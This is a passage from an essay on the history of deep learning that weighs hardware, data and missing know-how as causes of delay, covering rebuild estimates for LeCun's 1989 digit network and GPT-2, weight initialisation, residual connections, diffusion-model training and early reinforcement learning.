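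The lack of computers and data seems to explain the decades of delay, but it explains the final years less well. Every team in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests could have bought the same kind of graphics card, yet the winners used support vector machines. But Schmidhuber's group had combined fast GPU code with a convolutional network in DanNet by 2011, without ImageNet, so more than one team could have put these parts together.

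### The hardware lottery

AlexNet depended on GPUs, which engineers had designed for graphics. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this kind of dependence is common. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, thinks neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Neural networks multiply large tables of numbers, which soon fills the narrow channel through which CPUs fetch data from memory. Researchers were already arguing in the early 1980s that neural networks needed machines that do many things in parallel. Companies and governments built parallel computers, but mostly for logic programs written in the languages LISP and Prolog. Developers also made a few chips for neural networks, but these chips were expensive to improve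 and had too few buyers. Neural networks also lacked good software. LISP suited rules and logic, and LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou had to write their own neural network simulator before they could train the digit reader.

Hooker's most striking evidence is that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. This is good evidence that GPUs lowered the cost, but it also shows that CPUs could do the job if someone bought enough of them. Hooker goes further and says that training networks with several layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible", but LeCun's team had trained a tiny one on a workstation in 1989.

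It is better to treat a badly suited chip as a multiplier on C*. Early experiments with GPUs reported speed-ups of about 20 to 70 times, equal to 7 to 10 years of progress at 20 months per doubling. AlexNet was 15 years ahead of the old trend, so the switch to GPUs may account for half to two thirds of that lead. A second GPU and nearly a week of training account for some of the rest.

The other half of Hooker's claim, that the winning ideas may not be the best ones, is much harder to test. Her main recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs), because manufacturers had tuned both for multiplying tables of numbers. Most researchers have since lost interest in capsule networks, either because the hardware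 held back a good idea or because the idea wasn't very good. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the Transformer. If chip designers keep optimising for it, rivals such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually refining all of it at once, may never get efficient hardware. Existing chips can still run text diffusion, though, and Google showed an experimental model that did so in 2025.

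Researchers can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would also create a market for it. This probably works better for ideas that have already shown promise, because a manufacturer has little reason to risk developing a chip for an untested one. By Hooker's figures, a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years.

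Sutskever thought in 2023 that none of this was a serious obstacle any more. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him which ideas he wanted to try but couldn't on current hardware, Sutskever answered that hardware was not a limitation, and that GPUs and TPUs were almost the same thing. He had access to a great deal of hardware, so his answer is useful evidence, but it can't settle the matter because researchers who have spent ten years on GPUs will tend to have ideas that run well on GPUs.

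### Rebuilding the 1989 digit reader

We can separate missing hardware from missing knowledge by estimating how early people could have built a system with today's knowledge but only the computers of the time. We call this a rebuild estimate. The most careful one is Karpathy's for LeCun's digit network, because he trained his version of the network.

He couldn't copy the original exactly. The 1989 images are probably lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, and he had to guess at some details, such as the formula for the starting weights. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, while the 1989 paper reported 102. He then added newer methods one after another.

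| Version | Passes through the training data | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function for choosing among classes | 23 | 87 |
| Modern version of gradient descent (AdamW) | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, with a simpler activation function (ReLU) | 80 | 32 |
| Copy of the 1989 network, about 7 times the data | 100 | 54 |
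| All the modern methods, about 7 times the data | not stated | 24 |

The new loss function removed every mistake on the training digits but made the test result slightly worse, which means the network was memorising its examples. The two changes that helped most both make memorising harder. Shifting the images gives the network slightly different digits on each pass. Dropout switches off a random quarter of the units in one layer at each step, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of them.

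Modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without any new data and without making the network slower to use. Training took almost four times as long, so the three days of 1989 would have become nearly 12, which was still practical. Extra data alone removed about a third of the mistakes. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He expected further large gains to need a bigger network, and wrote that in 1989 he would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer.

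So for this task, a good part of what was missing was knowledge. Karpathy seems to have judged each change by its score on the test digits, which makes the final figure look a little too good, and he used a different set of digits. But a drop from 82 errors to 32 is too big for either to fully explain.

A much larger problem is how anyone in 1989 could have learned which methods to try. Karpathy already knew, and his laptop repeated the original run in about 90 seconds. Suppose a researcher without that knowledge needed 50 full-length trials to find the same recipe. The trials would take about four hours on Karpathy's laptop, but 600 days on one 1989 workstation, at 12 days each. People learn what works by running experiments, so researchers in 1989 lacked some of this knowledge because they lacked compute.

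The best chip also depends on the size of the network. Karpathy's code ran more slowly on an A100, a powerful GPU for data centres, than on the laptop's CPU, probably because the rebuilt network was too small to keep the GPU busy. A 1989 researcher would have needed to rewrite the training procedure or train a much bigger network to benefit from a modern graphics card.

### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

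Rebuild estimates for language models are calculations on paper. The blogger dynomight asked whether anyone could have trained GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 that first drew wide attention to computer-written text, on the best machine of 2005. That was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, so dynomight compared four estimates, from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21, and settled on 10^21. The rest is division:

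10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

No training run goes at full speed, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. BlueGene/L had tens of thousands of processors. A realistic speed might be 10% to 30% of the maximum, but this range is a guess because nobody has measured it. The table also shows how much the total compute matters.

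| GPT-2's training compute | At full speed | At 30% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 8 days | 26 days | 79 days |
| 10^21 FLOP | 41 days | 138 days | 413 days |
| 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 103 days | 344 days | 2.8 years |

On the middle estimate, the machine would have needed between four and a half months and fourteen months.

Limited memory would have made this harder, though not impossible. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. During training the computer has to store four numbers for each one (the weight itself, its slope and two running averages that the training method uses), which comes to about 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number. BlueGene/L had far more memory than that in total, but only about half a gigabyte on each node (a small unit with its own processors). Programmers would have had to split every copy of the model across at least 48 nodes, and more in practice, because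 the network's intermediate results also need memory. Engineers do this routinely today, but in 2005 they would have had to write the software from scratch.

Enough text to train GPT-2 existed around 2005, but Google had it and the Livermore laboratory did not. In January 2006 Google gathered the 1.8 trillion tokens that Wissner-Gross lists under 2005, well over a hundred times as much text as the 40 gigabytes GPT-2 learned from. One of dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough text in 2005, because OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's with the help of Reddit users' votes, and Reddit only started that year. Without those votes, somebody would have needed another way to pick out the well-written pages.

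The largest correction is for trial runs. A March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that even today, final training runs account for a minority of spending on R&D compute. If the trials took only as much compute as the final run, the two together would have occupied the world's fastest computer, BlueGene/L, for between nine months and a little over two years. BlueGene/L's cost, spread over five years, was $58 million a year, so the final run alone would have used $22 million to $66 million of machine time. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy puts the cost of the actual 2019 run at about $43,000.

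So the hardware for GPT-2 existed 14 years before GPT-2 did, but only a government could have afforded it, and the laboratory had bought the machine for work on nuclear weapons. The formula at the start gives no single answer here because C₀ depends on whose budget we mean. The shortfall in 2005 was small for a national laboratory but enormous for a university group.

The estimate also depends on what "today's knowledge" means. Karpathy reported in the same 2026 post that he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests after three hours on eight H100 GPUs, for $73. At the chips' rated speed, that run used at most 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a tenth of dynomight's figure. BlueGene/L could have done it in 12 to 37 days at the same 10% to 30%. Time travellers from 2026 would therefore finish in about a tenth of the time needed by those from 2019. This somewhat overstates what knowledge alone could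 have achieved in 2005, because the people who prepared the newer training text used later language models to help choose good pages.

Epoch AI made a more extreme estimate with a simulator of large training runs. It found that GTX 580 cards, the type used to train AlexNet, could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP, at least as large as GPT-4's, in three months. This would have taken 16 million cards at around $300 each, or about $5 billion, compared with roughly $400 million for the GPUs that OpenAI actually used. At about 240 watts per card, they would have drawn almost 4 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Epoch AI deliberately set cost aside, so its estimate is a limiting case. The chips available by 2012 could in principle have done the run, but their price was the obstacle.

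John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, has given a less extreme estimate for ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. In a December 2025 interview with the software company Cursor, he thought that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind it, in 2018 or 2019. That would mean missing knowledge delayed it by three or four years. His estimate is an informed opinion and not a calculation, but the compute was available. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2017.

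### Would it have happened anyway?

Patel asked Sutskever in their interview how much later the deep-learning revolution would have come if Sutskever, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed "maybe like a year", and then "a modest number of years maximum". Rebuild estimates can give the impression that people had the machines and failed to use them, but his answer suggests otherwise.

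He reasoned that GPUs would have kept improving anyway. With faster chips, training a large network takes less clever engineering, and ImageNet, which was very hard to handle when it came out, would soon have been easy to download. Sooner or later someone would have experimented with both and found that it worked.

Patel had also asked whether it was odd that the data, the GPUs and the Transformer all arrived at about the same time. Sutskever thought it was less odd than it looked, because they share a cause. Smaller transistors made computers cheap enough for people to own. People then connected their computers, which created the internet and its huge supply of text and pictures. Smaller transistors also made GPUs faster, and games gave companies a reason to sell them. He conceded that in a different history GPUs might have come five years before or after the data.

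If chips, data and know-how all depend on cheaper transistors, they will tend to arrive within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to tell how much the lack of each one contributed to a delay. In 1995 the web had too few photographs for Li to build ImageNet, partly because computers and cameras were still expensive.

The one-year guess depends on how quickly compute doubles. It grows fourfold in a year if it doubles every 6 months, but only by about 50% if it doubles every 20 months. The fast growth after 2010 came mostly from higher spending, and AlexNet's success was one reason people spent more. If compute had stayed on the old trend, researchers would have needed another 15 years to reach AlexNet's size.

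Still, the evidence suggests that without Hinton's group, progress in image recognition would have been delayed only briefly. Sevilla and colleagues see the trend speeding up from about 2010, two years before AlexNet, with no visible break when AlexNet appeared. DanNet was already winning contests in 2011. GPUs were on sale and other people were using them for neural networks, so someone else would probably have built an equivalent of AlexNet within one to three years. Language models are harder to be confident about, because a few companies had to decide to spend millions of dollars on a method that might not have improved any further. Sutskever himself added that nobody can rerun history to check.

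His guess is compatible with the rebuild estimates. He considers removing a few people while the rest of the field carries on learning, which might have delayed AlexNet by a year. The rebuild estimates are about giving people in the past everything the field later learned, which might have brought GPT-2 forward by a decade. Both can be true if the knowledge came from thousands of experiments by many people, none of whom was essential.

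dynomight's explanation of the missing 2005 model fits this. As computing got cheaper, more people could afford experiments, good results attracted more researchers and money, and those paid for bigger experiments. In 1961 American engineers knew most of the physics of a moon landing and could plan towards it. In 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models much, what a good one would cost, or how good it would be. dynomight suggests that a single sentence from the future, giving the 10^21 figure and the fact that the result is useful, would probably have been enough to make people start earlier.

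A rebuild estimate leaves out the search for that sentence. It gives the earliest date when the machines were good enough, so we can use it to rule out hardware as the obstacle after that date. We can't use it to work out how long people who had the machines would have taken to find the answer, because it doesn't include the time they would have spent on failed experiments and on other ideas that looked just as promising in 2005. BlueGene/L could have run any of those ideas too, and most of them would have been a waste of money.

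No one can make such an estimate for an idea that hasn't worked yet. The waiting-time formula requires C*, and people knew that figure for GPT-2 only after OpenAI had trained it. A forecaster in 2005 could have projected computer budgets fairly well for the next decade without knowing which level of compute to look for.

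## The details that let deep networks train

A network can fail to train even on a fast enough computer. Until about 2010, adding layers to an ordinary network often made it worse, although backpropagation and the idea of stacking layers were both sound. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with up to five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and recorded the numbers inside each layer during training. They traced much of the trouble to the size of the random starting weights and the shape of the activation function, each of which takes about one line of code.

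### How the signal fades

Before training, a programmer fills the network with random weights. A unit with n inputs then computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the weights and inputs are independent and average zero. Each product then has a variance of Var(w) × Var(x), and the variances of the n products add up:

Var(s) = n × Var(w) × Var(x)

So each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n × Var(w). This assumes that the activation function passes small numbers through almost unchanged, as tanh does (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is steepest at zero). After d layers of equal width,

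Var(output) = [n × Var(w)]^d × Var(input)

The usual rule in 2010 was to draw each weight uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. A uniform draw from −a to a has a variance of a²/3, so n × Var(w) is 1/3 at any width, and each layer divides the signal's variance by 3. Ten layers divide the variance by 59,049 and the signal's typical size, the square root of the variance, by 243. The top layer then gives nearly the same output for every picture.

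| n × Var(w) | Variance left after 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.00002 | 10^-24 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 7 × 10^23 |

In practice the signal soon stops growing like this because it reaches the flat ends of the activation curve. A network with two or three layers works acceptably with any of these values, so people who trained small networks had little reason to worry about them.

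The gradient has the same problem in the other direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient at each unit as

gradient = slope of the activation function × sum of (weight × gradient from the layer above)

Many early networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with the formula σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). Its slope is σ × (1 − σ), which is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers, the slopes therefore multiply the gradient by at most 0.25^10, or about 10^-6. The old starting weights shrink it by another factor of 243, so the combined multiplier is at most about 4 × 10^-9.

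Larger weights don't solve this. To cancel a slope of 0.25, n × Var(w) would have to be 16. But sigmoid outputs average about 0.5, so weights that large would typically push a unit's input to around 2 or −2, where the slope is only about 0.1. Fleuret explains in his lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, that the gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if the weights are badly scaled or if the units operate on the flat parts of the curve.

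Glorot and Bengio found that the outputs of the top hidden layer in their sigmoid networks quickly got stuck near zero. Their explanation is that random features are useless to the output layer at first, so training pushes their contribution towards zero. This is harmless with tanh, which is steepest at zero, but a sigmoid's output is near zero only at its flat end, where almost no gradient gets through to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did.

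The tanh networks were harder to diagnose because checking the weight gradients alone would not have revealed a problem in any particular layer. The gradient for a weight is the signal entering the weight multiplied by the gradient coming back from above. At the start of training, the signal fades on the way up and the gradient fades on the way down, so their product has the same size in every layer. Glorot and Bengio measured this, to their surprise, before their algebra explained it.

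### Remedies up to 2010

Researchers first solved the problem for recurrent networks, which suffer from it most. A recurrent network that reads 100 words applies the same weights 100 times, much like a network with 100 layers. The LSTM of 1997 gives each unit a memory cell, which it updates by addition:

new cell = old cell + gate × new input

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the input the cell stores. The cell adds this gated input to its old value, so the slope of the new value with respect to the old one is exactly 1, and 1 multiplied by itself 100 times is still 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM could link events more than 1,000 steps apart. Another 18 years passed before a similar use of addition let people train ordinary networks with over 100 layers.

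In 2006, Hinton and two colleagues introduced layer-by-layer pretraining. They trained the bottom layer alone, without labels, to model the input pictures, then trained each higher layer in turn to model the outputs of the one below. Finally, they trained the whole network with labels. The network misclassified 1.25% of the digits in a standard benchmark, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine. Glorot and Bengio write that nobody seems to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006, although LeCun's convolutional networks are an exception.

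James Martens showed in 2010 that a better training method could train deep networks without pretraining. His method, Hessian-free optimisation, estimates how the slope changes as well as the slope itself. It can then take long steps in directions where the slope is tiny but steady, as it is when the gradient has faded. By his account, it beat Hinton's earlier pretrained results on the same tasks. Sutskever told the Lex Fridman Podcast that ten layers impressed him because a neuron can fire only about ten times in the tenth of a second that a person needs to recognise an object. After that, his main doubt was whether there was enough compute.

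Glorot and Bengio's remedy was much simpler. To keep the signal constant on the way up, n × Var(w) has to equal 1, where n is the size of the layer below. To keep the gradient constant on the way down, the same has to hold with the size of the layer above. They compromised on

Var(w) = 2 / (n_below + n_above)

which satisfies both conditions when the layers are equally wide. They tested it on four sets of small pictures, one of which they made themselves from overlapping triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. The table gives the test errors of networks with five hidden layers.

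| Activation and starting weights | Shapes | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, old weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, old weights | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign, new weights | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.80% | 68.13% |

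Softsign is like tanh but flattens out more gradually. On the shapes, the new starting weights cut the tanh network's errors by over 40%, while the sigmoid network did little better than guessing among the nine possible answers. On the digits, the same changes made a difference of half a percentage point or less. Digits were a very common test at the time, so researchers could easily have tried better starting weights and seen almost no benefit.

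Glorot and Bengio also tried methods that use curvature to set a separate learning rate for each weight. These methods helped networks that started from the old initial weights, but not as much as switching to the new initial weights did. Using the methods with the new initial weights worked better still.

### A square root that may have gone missing

*Efficient BackProp*, a 1998 chapter by LeCun and others, had essentially given the right scale for the weights well before 2010. It recommended a standard deviation of 1/√n, which makes n × Var(w) equal to 1. The common rule in 2010 instead drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes n × Var(w) equal to 1/3. Somebody may have confused the standard deviation with the limit of the range, but this is only a guess.

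When Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit reader, he worked from a copy of the 1989 paper that gives the limit for the starting weights as "2 4 / F", where F is the number of inputs to a unit. He suspects that the file lost a decimal point and a square root, and that the team used 2.4/√F.

With the square root, n × Var(w) is 1.92 at any width. Without it, the product is only 0.0192 for a unit with 100 inputs, and a signal passing through four layers of such units becomes about 2,700 times weaker. Someone who followed the printed formula could have built the correct architecture, watched it learn almost nothing, and blamed the architecture. Karpathy noticed the problem because he already knew what the formula should look like. If he is right, LeCun's team used a better scale in 1989 than the common rule of 2010.

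### How pretraining became optional

The next change was to the activation function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so along a path where every unit's input is positive, only the weights can shrink the gradient. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) reported that deep networks of these units could reach their best performance without pretraining if they had plenty of labelled examples.

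ReLUs also speed up training. The AlexNet team found that a four-layer convolutional network reached a given training error six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. At the pre-2010 rate of 20 months per doubling, computers would have taken more than four years to provide the same speed-up. But Karpathy saw no substantial gain when he replaced tanh with ReLUs in the tiny 1989 network.

ReLUs also require different starting weights. A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, which halves the signal's mean square, so n × Var(w) has to be 2 instead of 1. With Glorot and Bengio's weights, 30 layers of ReLUs would divide the variance by about a billion.

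In 2013, Sutskever, Martens and two colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent could match Martens's elaborate method if it had well-chosen starting weights and momentum. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one:

v_new = μ × v_old − ε × ∂E/∂W

W_new = W_old + v_new

If the slope keeps pointing the same way, momentum lengthens the steps to 1/(1 − μ) times their original length, where μ is the momentum coefficient, or 100 times if μ is 0.99. Momentum couldn't make up for poor starting weights, and a network with good starting weights did much worse without well-tuned momentum. So a researcher who tested momentum on a network with poor starting weights would have wrongly concluded that momentum didn't help.

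By then it was clear that researchers had misread why pretraining worked. Pretraining taught the network features from unlabelled pictures, but it also replaced badly scaled random weights with usable ones. Researchers focused mostly on the features, yet usable weights turned out to be enough for supervised training with plenty of labels, as in AlexNet, which started from random weights.

It was reasonable to conclude, mistakenly, that the features mattered. Glorot and Bengio cite evidence that pretraining led to solutions that did better on new examples, and that its advantage didn't disappear as the training set grew. But a lasting advantage could also mean that the networks were hard to train without pretraining, since more data wouldn't fix that. Bengio and colleagues had also found in 2007 that training networks one layer at a time with labels beat ordinary training, so unlabelled data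 couldn't have been the whole explanation.

Pretraining remained useful where labels were scarce, and the term has since come back for language models, where it means training all the layers together to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Learning from unlabelled data was a good idea, but it didn't have to be done one layer at a time.

Anyone who knew backpropagation in 1986 could have derived better starting weights in a few lines of algebra, but showing that they mattered was much harder. Glorot and Bengio's shapes experiment used at least 5 million updates, with ten pictures each, on a network of about 5 million weights. That is roughly 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or 25,000 times as much as the 1989 digit run, and would have taken the 1989 workstation about 200 years. A smaller experiment might have shown the effect sooner, but digits barely showed it, so somebody would have needed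 a reason to design one.

### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Good starting weights set the right scale only at the start, and training then changes the weights. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, corrects the scale at every step. It takes a unit's values across the current batch of examples and computes

normalised value = (value − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

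After normalising a layer's inputs, batch normalisation multiplies them by one learned number and adds another, in case a different scale works better. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that an image network reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. They thought this was because each layer's inputs stayed stable while the layers below changed. In 2018, three years after their paper, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those inputs unstable and found that batch normalisation still helped, so the original explanation was probably wrong.

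Better starting weights and normalisation let people train networks with tens of layers, but a different problem then appeared. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The deeper network made more errors on both the training and the test pictures. Memorising the training pictures can't have been the cause, because that would have reduced the errors on them.

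This result is strange because the 56-layer network should be able to do everything the 20-layer one can. If 20 of its layers were copied from the trained 20-layer network and the other 36 passed their input on unchanged, the two networks would give identical answers. So good weights exist, but gradient descent fails to find them. Kaiming He and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, where training three times as long didn't help.

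They fixed it by adding each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to a block of two or three layers and F(x) is what those layers compute. If the block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is much easier than making several layers copy their input exactly. These shortcuts, called residual connections, add no weights and almost no arithmetic. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's top answer was wrong.

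| Layers | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts made training faster but hardly changed the final result. The 34-layer network did slightly worse than the 18-layer one without shortcuts, but clearly better with them. The difference was far larger on CIFAR-10 at 110 layers, where the plain network got more than 60% of pictures wrong and the residual one got 6.43% wrong. A residual network with 1,202 layers still learned its training pictures almost perfectly, but its test error rose to 7.93%. He and colleagues attributed this to having too few pictures for so large a network.

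In a residual connection, the slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), so the gradient can pass down through the 1 even when F′ is tiny, as in the LSTM. People often use this to explain why residual connections help, but He and colleagues had measured the gradients in their plain networks and found that batch normalisation already kept them healthy. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found the same pattern in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse without shortcuts and 1.51 times worse with them.

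The parts of this remedy were old. Statistics textbooks in the 1990s described connecting a network's input directly to its output. Earlier in 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, which use learned gates, like those of the LSTM, to control their shortcuts. Kaiming He and colleagues left out the gates, so every shortcut is always fully open. They point out that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers.

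Compute was not the obstacle either, since the 152-layer residual network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a 19-layer network from the year before. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 3.57% of pictures, compared with about 15% for AlexNet.

### Diffusion models from 2015 to 2020

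Diffusion models also needed a few small changes before they worked well. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues borrowed the idea from physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). Their method adds a little random noise to a picture, repeats this many times until only noise is left, and trains a network to undo each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and undoes the steps from last to first. If each step is small enough, undoing it means drawing from a bell curve, so the network only has to supply the curve's mean and spread.

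They trained fully connected networks (multi-layer perceptrons) or similar ones to do this, and let training choose how much noise to add at each step. Training aimed to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real pictures. The method ran on digits and small photographs, but according to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality pictures.

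Song and Ermon came closer in 2019 with a related method, described in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. They trained a network to estimate the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, then made pictures by following that direction from a random start. The training loss fluctuated on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but settled when they added practically invisible noise, with a variance of 0.0001. Their full method trains the network on many noise levels and makes pictures by starting with the strongest, because training only on realistic pictures wouldn't prepare the network for the random images it has to start from.

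Pictures from Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. FID dates from 2017, so the 2015 team couldn't have used it.

Ho and colleagues kept the 2015 idea and changed how they trained it. They fixed the noise schedule at 1,000 steps and the spread of each reverse step at set values. For the network they used a U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it again, with attention added at one of the smaller sizes. They also had the network predict the noise itself. A noisy picture at step t is

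x_t = √ā_t × x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) × ε

where x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ā_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The network sees x_t and t and has to guess ε. Anyone who knows ε can work out x₀, so predicting the noise is mathematically just another way of predicting the mean.

The last change was to the loss. The likelihood bound multiplies the squared error at each step by a weight that depends on t. With their schedule, and the larger of the two spreads they tried, an error at step 2 counts about 50 times as much as an equal error at step 500. But at step 2 the noise is too faint to see, while at step 500 the network has to work out the main shapes. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and used

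loss = average of ‖ε − predicted ε‖²

over all steps equally. They tested combinations of these choices on CIFAR-10.

| Network predicts | Loss | Spread of each reverse step | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Likelihood bound | Learned | 23.69 |
| Mean | Likelihood bound | Fixed | 13.22 |
| Mean | Unweighted | Fixed | Unstable |
| Noise | Likelihood bound | Fixed | 13.51 |
| Noise | Unweighted | Fixed | 3.17 |

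The top row is close to the 2015 recipe, but with the new network and a fixed noise schedule, and it scores slightly better than Song and Ermon's model. Much of the progress may have come from the network, but we can't say how much because the comparison doesn't include the 2015 network. Fixing the spread instead of learning it lowered the score from 23.69 to 13.22.

The other two changes helped only together, so anyone who tried them one at a time would have rejected both. Predicting noise alone made no real difference, and dropping the weights alone made training unstable, but doing both brought the score to 3.17.

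The choice of score also mattered. Dropping the weights made the model's likelihood score slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per colour value instead of 3.70. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of those bits described details too fine to see. A team that judged its models by likelihood, which the 2015 method was designed to maximise, would have rejected the best version.

*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) and *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) both repeat the finding that the simpler loss gives better pictures than the true bound. Ho and colleagues' score of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 narrowly beat the 3.26 of the best comparable adversarial network, but such networks were still ahead on larger pictures. On photographs of churches, for example, Ho and colleagues scored 7.89 and the adversarial StyleGAN2 scored 3.86. That is why 2021 is the better date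 for the working system.

Hardware explains little of this wait. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on Google chips that they compare to eight V100 graphics cards. On hardware 20 times slower, training would have taken about nine days, which a university group could have managed in 2015. Some parts of the method were newer than that, such as the Transformer's position encoding, which they used to give the network the step number. But the unweighted loss has a shorter formula than the one it replaced, and somebody could have tried it in 2015.

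### What large models still use

*Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026), which applies diffusion to physical simulations, still describes noise prediction as widely used. Many newer image generators instead predict a mixture of noise and picture, and use a Transformer in place of the U-Net.

The best evidence about language models comes from openly released ones, because the companies behind the leading closed models publish few such details. Practically all the open models use residual connections and normalisation, although Transformers usually normalise across the units of a layer for each token separately rather than across a batch. Smoother or gated variants have mostly replaced the original ReLU. Most of these models are trained with AdamW, which includes momentum. Layer-by-layer pretraining and Hessian-free optimisation are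 no longer used for language models, and Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs, though gates remain common.

Starting weights still need some care. Each residual connection adds its block's variance to the signal, so N blocks of equal variance add N times as much as one block. OpenAI multiplied the starting weights of GPT-2's residual layers by 1/√N, which keeps the total added variance the same at any depth.

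However, normalisation has made the exact scale of the initial weights much less critical. DeepSeek started all of V3's weights with a standard deviation of 0.006. The model's main width is 7,168, and for a unit with that many inputs, n × Var(w) is about 0.26, which is lower than the 1/3 that Glorot and Bengio identified as a problem. Ten plain layers with that value would weaken a signal by a factor of almost 900. V3 has 61 layers and trains without trouble because it rescales the signal before each block and the shortcuts carry the original signal past the block.

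## The details that made learning from rewards work

A digit reader learns from pictures with the right answer attached. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a score. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. The method that Ronald Williams published in 1992 is the basic version:

W_new = W_old + ε × A × ∂log π/∂W

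Here π is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and A, the advantage, is how much higher the reward was than expected. Training makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Failures in reinforcement learning are hard to diagnose because the network's own actions produce its training data. Even a badly tuned digit reader trains on every labelled digit, but a badly tuned reinforcement learner keeps taking poor actions, gets almost no reward, and so never collects the data it would need to improve. A bug, a wrong learning rate and a task that is too hard can all produce the same flat reward curve.

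Some errors don't produce a flat learning curve. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2 with rewards when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently, but it produced the kind of text that raters had been told to mark down. The team noticed only after the run had finished.

### How much of PPO was in the code

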